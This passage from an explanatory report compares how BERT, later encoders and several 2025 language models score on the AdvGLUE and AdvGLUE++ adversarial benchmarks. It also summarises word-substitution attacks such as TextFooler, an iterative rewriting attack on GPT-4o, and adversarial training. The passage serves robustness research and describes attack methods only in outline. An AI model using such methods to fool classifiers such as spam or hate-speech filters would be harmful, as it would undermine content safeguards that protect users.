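Wang and colleagues tested BERT-large, which they fine-tuned with a different random seed from the BERT they had attacked. The last column shows the score of a classifier that always gives the most common label in AdvGLUE.

| Task | BERT, ordinary accuracy | BERT on AdvGLUE | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.2% | 33.0% | 58.5% |
| QQP | 90.7% | 37.9% | 70.4% |
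| MNLI (matched/mismatched) | 85.8/85.6% | 28.7/27.1% | 37.9% |
| RTE | 69.0% | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| QNLI | 91.9% | 39.8% | 59.3% |

BERT does worse on every task than always giving the same answer would. This is less surprising given that the filters kept only word edits and rewrites that had already fooled a very similar model.

The table shows no clear ranking of sentiment, entailment and paraphrase by loss of accuracy. BERT's accuracy fell by 60 points on SST-2, by 57 to 59 on MNLI and by 53 on QQP. It fell by only 28 on RTE, but it was much lower there to begin with. The mix of examples also differs between tasks. MNLI includes 387 hand-written items, of which BERT got only about 18% right, although removing them would raise its MNLI accuracy by just two or three points.

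On QQP, BERT also has an F1 score of 16.56. The only counts that match both figures are 26 correct answers on 125 paraphrases (21%) and 134 on 297 non-paraphrases (45%). This fits the expectation that attacks that edit only one sentence succeed more easily on paraphrases.

In the unfiltered results, averaged over the three attacked models, TextFooler succeeded 48.6% of the time on QQP and 61.5% on MNLI, while BERT-Attack succeeded 43.7% of the time on QQP and 65.0% on MNLI. Paraphrase detectors therefore seem somewhat harder to fool with these edits than entailment models, perhaps because most QQP pairs are non-paraphrases and changing a word rarely makes two different questions look alike.

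### Old examples and fresh attacks

A fixed test set measures transfer, meaning how often examples found against one model also fool another. Jin and colleagues measured both transfer and fresh attacks for TextFooler, so their results show how much the two success rates can differ.

| Data | Model tested | Ordinary accuracy | On examples made against BERT | Attacked afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
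| SNLI | InferSent | 84.3% | 58.2% | 3.5% |
| SNLI | ESIM | 86.5% | 54.6% | 5.1% |
| IMDB | Convolutional network | 89.2% | 84.1% | 0.0% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 85.1% | 0.3% |

On IMDB, adversarial examples made to fool BERT barely affect the convolutional network, but when TextFooler attacks that network directly, it fools it on every review the network had classified correctly. Adversarial examples transfer better on SNLI, but they still cause fewer than half as many errors as a direct attack.

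The BERT that Wang and colleagues attacked got none of AdvGLUE's word edits right, because the filters kept only those that fooled it. A second BERT, which they fine-tuned with a different random seed, got 42% of TextFooler's examples and 45% of BERT-Attack's right, averaged over the five tasks. Many of the attacks' successes evidently depended on details of one fine-tuning run.

AdvGLUE reduces the problem by keeping only edits that fool three models, which makes it harder than a random sample of BERT's adversarial examples. A new model's error rate on AdvGLUE is still only a lower bound on how often that model can be fooled. The benchmark also puts BERT and RoBERTa at a disadvantage because they were used to choose the examples, although ELECTRA, which was not, still did worse than RoBERTa.

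### Later encoders

These are the 2021 averages over the five tasks, with accuracy on word edits from two familiar attacks:

| Model (large versions) | Ordinary GLUE score | AdvGLUE | TextFooler's edits | BERT-Attack's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1% | 48.0% |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7% | 73.5% |
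| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1% | 68.0% |

ELECTRA has the best score on ordinary text but the second-worst on AdvGLUE, so doing better on ordinary text doesn't guarantee doing better on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa is much better than BERT on entailment, with 58.4% on matched MNLI and 78.9% on RTE. On QQP it gets 60.4%, below the 70.4% it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

DeBERTa looks weaker against fresh attacks. Most of the attacks Belde and colleagues ran against it in 2025 succeeded, though they tested only single texts and did not have people filter the edited examples.

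### Language models in 2025 and 2026

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports AdvGLUE scores for large language models that were prompted to choose a label, without fine-tuning. The models below were tested in November and December, almost certainly of 2025. Most are the smaller, faster versions in their families, and the one the study calls GPT-5 is GPT-5 mini.

Each cell gives accuracy on AdvGLUE, then on AdvGLUE++, a much larger set. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same testing platform, describes AdvGLUE++ as 38,054 examples made by running the five word-level attacks against three older language models (Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B). It doesn't mention any filtering of the examples by people.

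| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.1 / 86.2 | 83.3 / 60.8 | 86.8 / 69.7 | 90.1 / 52.8 | 81.8 / 74.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.3 / 82.1 | 79.5 / 55.3 | 73.6 / 47.1 | 90.1 / 52.8 | 80.4 / 82.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.1 / 83.4 | 80.8 / 54.6 | 65.3 / 32.0 | 96.3 / 55.0 | 79.7 / 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.5 / 78.5 | 75.6 / 45.5 | 74.4 / 60.9 | 91.4 / 43.1 | 79.1 / 59.8 |

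On AdvGLUE, all four later models score far above BERT's 27% to 41%. Wang and colleagues estimated human performance by measuring how often a single annotator matched the majority on the filtered examples, which was 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Gemini 3 Flash is within about six points of the human estimate on each of the five tasks.

The comparison with BERT is imperfect because the newer models appear to have been tested on AdvGLUE's public development set (the number of examples in each task matches), while BERT's scores come from the hidden test set. The public examples have been online since 2021, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 mini on QQP is also only three of 78 pairs.

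Scores for prompted models also mix errors caused by the edits with errors the models would make on the original examples. GPT-4o got only 50.4% on AdvGLUE's MNLI examples, less than DeBERTa in 2021. Fine-tuning teaches a model a dataset's conventions, such as when a hypothesis counts as neutral, and GPT-4o may not follow those conventions even on unedited pairs. Deniz and colleagues don't report accuracy on the originals, so the effect of the edits is unknown. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which tests compressed language models on AdvGLUE++, uses a better measure, accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the edited examples.

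Scores on the two sets differ most for RTE, where all four models score at least 90% on AdvGLUE but between 43% and 55% on AdvGLUE++, which is about chance. Unchecked edits may have changed the correct answer in many RTE examples while leaving most SST-2 sentiment labels correct. This is more likely than attacks designed for language models transferring better to other language models, which should lower SST-2 scores too. All four models score higher on SST-2 in AdvGLUE++ than in AdvGLUE. If unchecked edits are the cause, the low AdvGLUE++ scores on entailment and paraphrase partly reflect wrong labels.

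In the 2026 study, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56.9 over the two sets, but a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs averaged 2.6. Nearly all of these tasks have two labels, so a model that always gave the same one would score far above 2.6. The imitation-trained model must usually have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because its reasoning ran past the limit of 2,048 tokens. Deniz and colleagues instead attribute the low score to training that makes the model overconfident and therefore sensitive to small edits.

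All of these scores for language models come from stored examples, not new attacks. Sultana and colleagues attacked GPT-4o directly in 2025, on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An existing attack that adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without feedback succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. Their own attack, which revises the text after each failure, succeeded on 47% to 97% of examples, though some of its rewrites differed greatly from the original. This suggests that a high score on stored examples is weak evidence of how a language model would fare against an attacker who can keep trying, but testing this directly for entailment and paraphrase would require the same experiment on those tasks.

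### Adversarial training

Jin and colleagues tested whether BERT can learn from TextFooler's examples. They attacked BERT on the SNLI and MR training sets, added the successful edits to the training data with their original labels, retrained BERT and attacked it again.

| Dataset | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 4.0% → 8.3% | 18.5% → 20.1% |
| MR | 11.5% → 18.7% | 16.7% → 21.0% |

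Training BERT on edited texts lowered TextFooler's success rate on SNLI only from 95.5% to 90.7%, assuming BERT's ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.4%. TextFooler can still choose among dozens of replacements for each word, so when BERT learns to resist some of them, the attack mostly switches to others. Some of TextFooler's edits also change the correct label, so training on them with the original labels may have taught BERT some wrong answers.

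SAFER, Hauser and colleagues' defence, and training on shared-word edits all worked better against the attacks they were tested on, but SAFER also made BERT more likely to miss edits that change the label.

On AdvGLUE, two methods that train on small changes to the model's internal word vectors had mixed results. SMART raised RoBERTa's average from 50.2 to 53.7 but lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3. With SMART, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 70.4% on RTE but fell from 50.8% to 45.6% on matched MNLI. FreeLB left RoBERTa's average almost unchanged at 50.5 but lowered its accuracy on matched MNLI to 31.6%.
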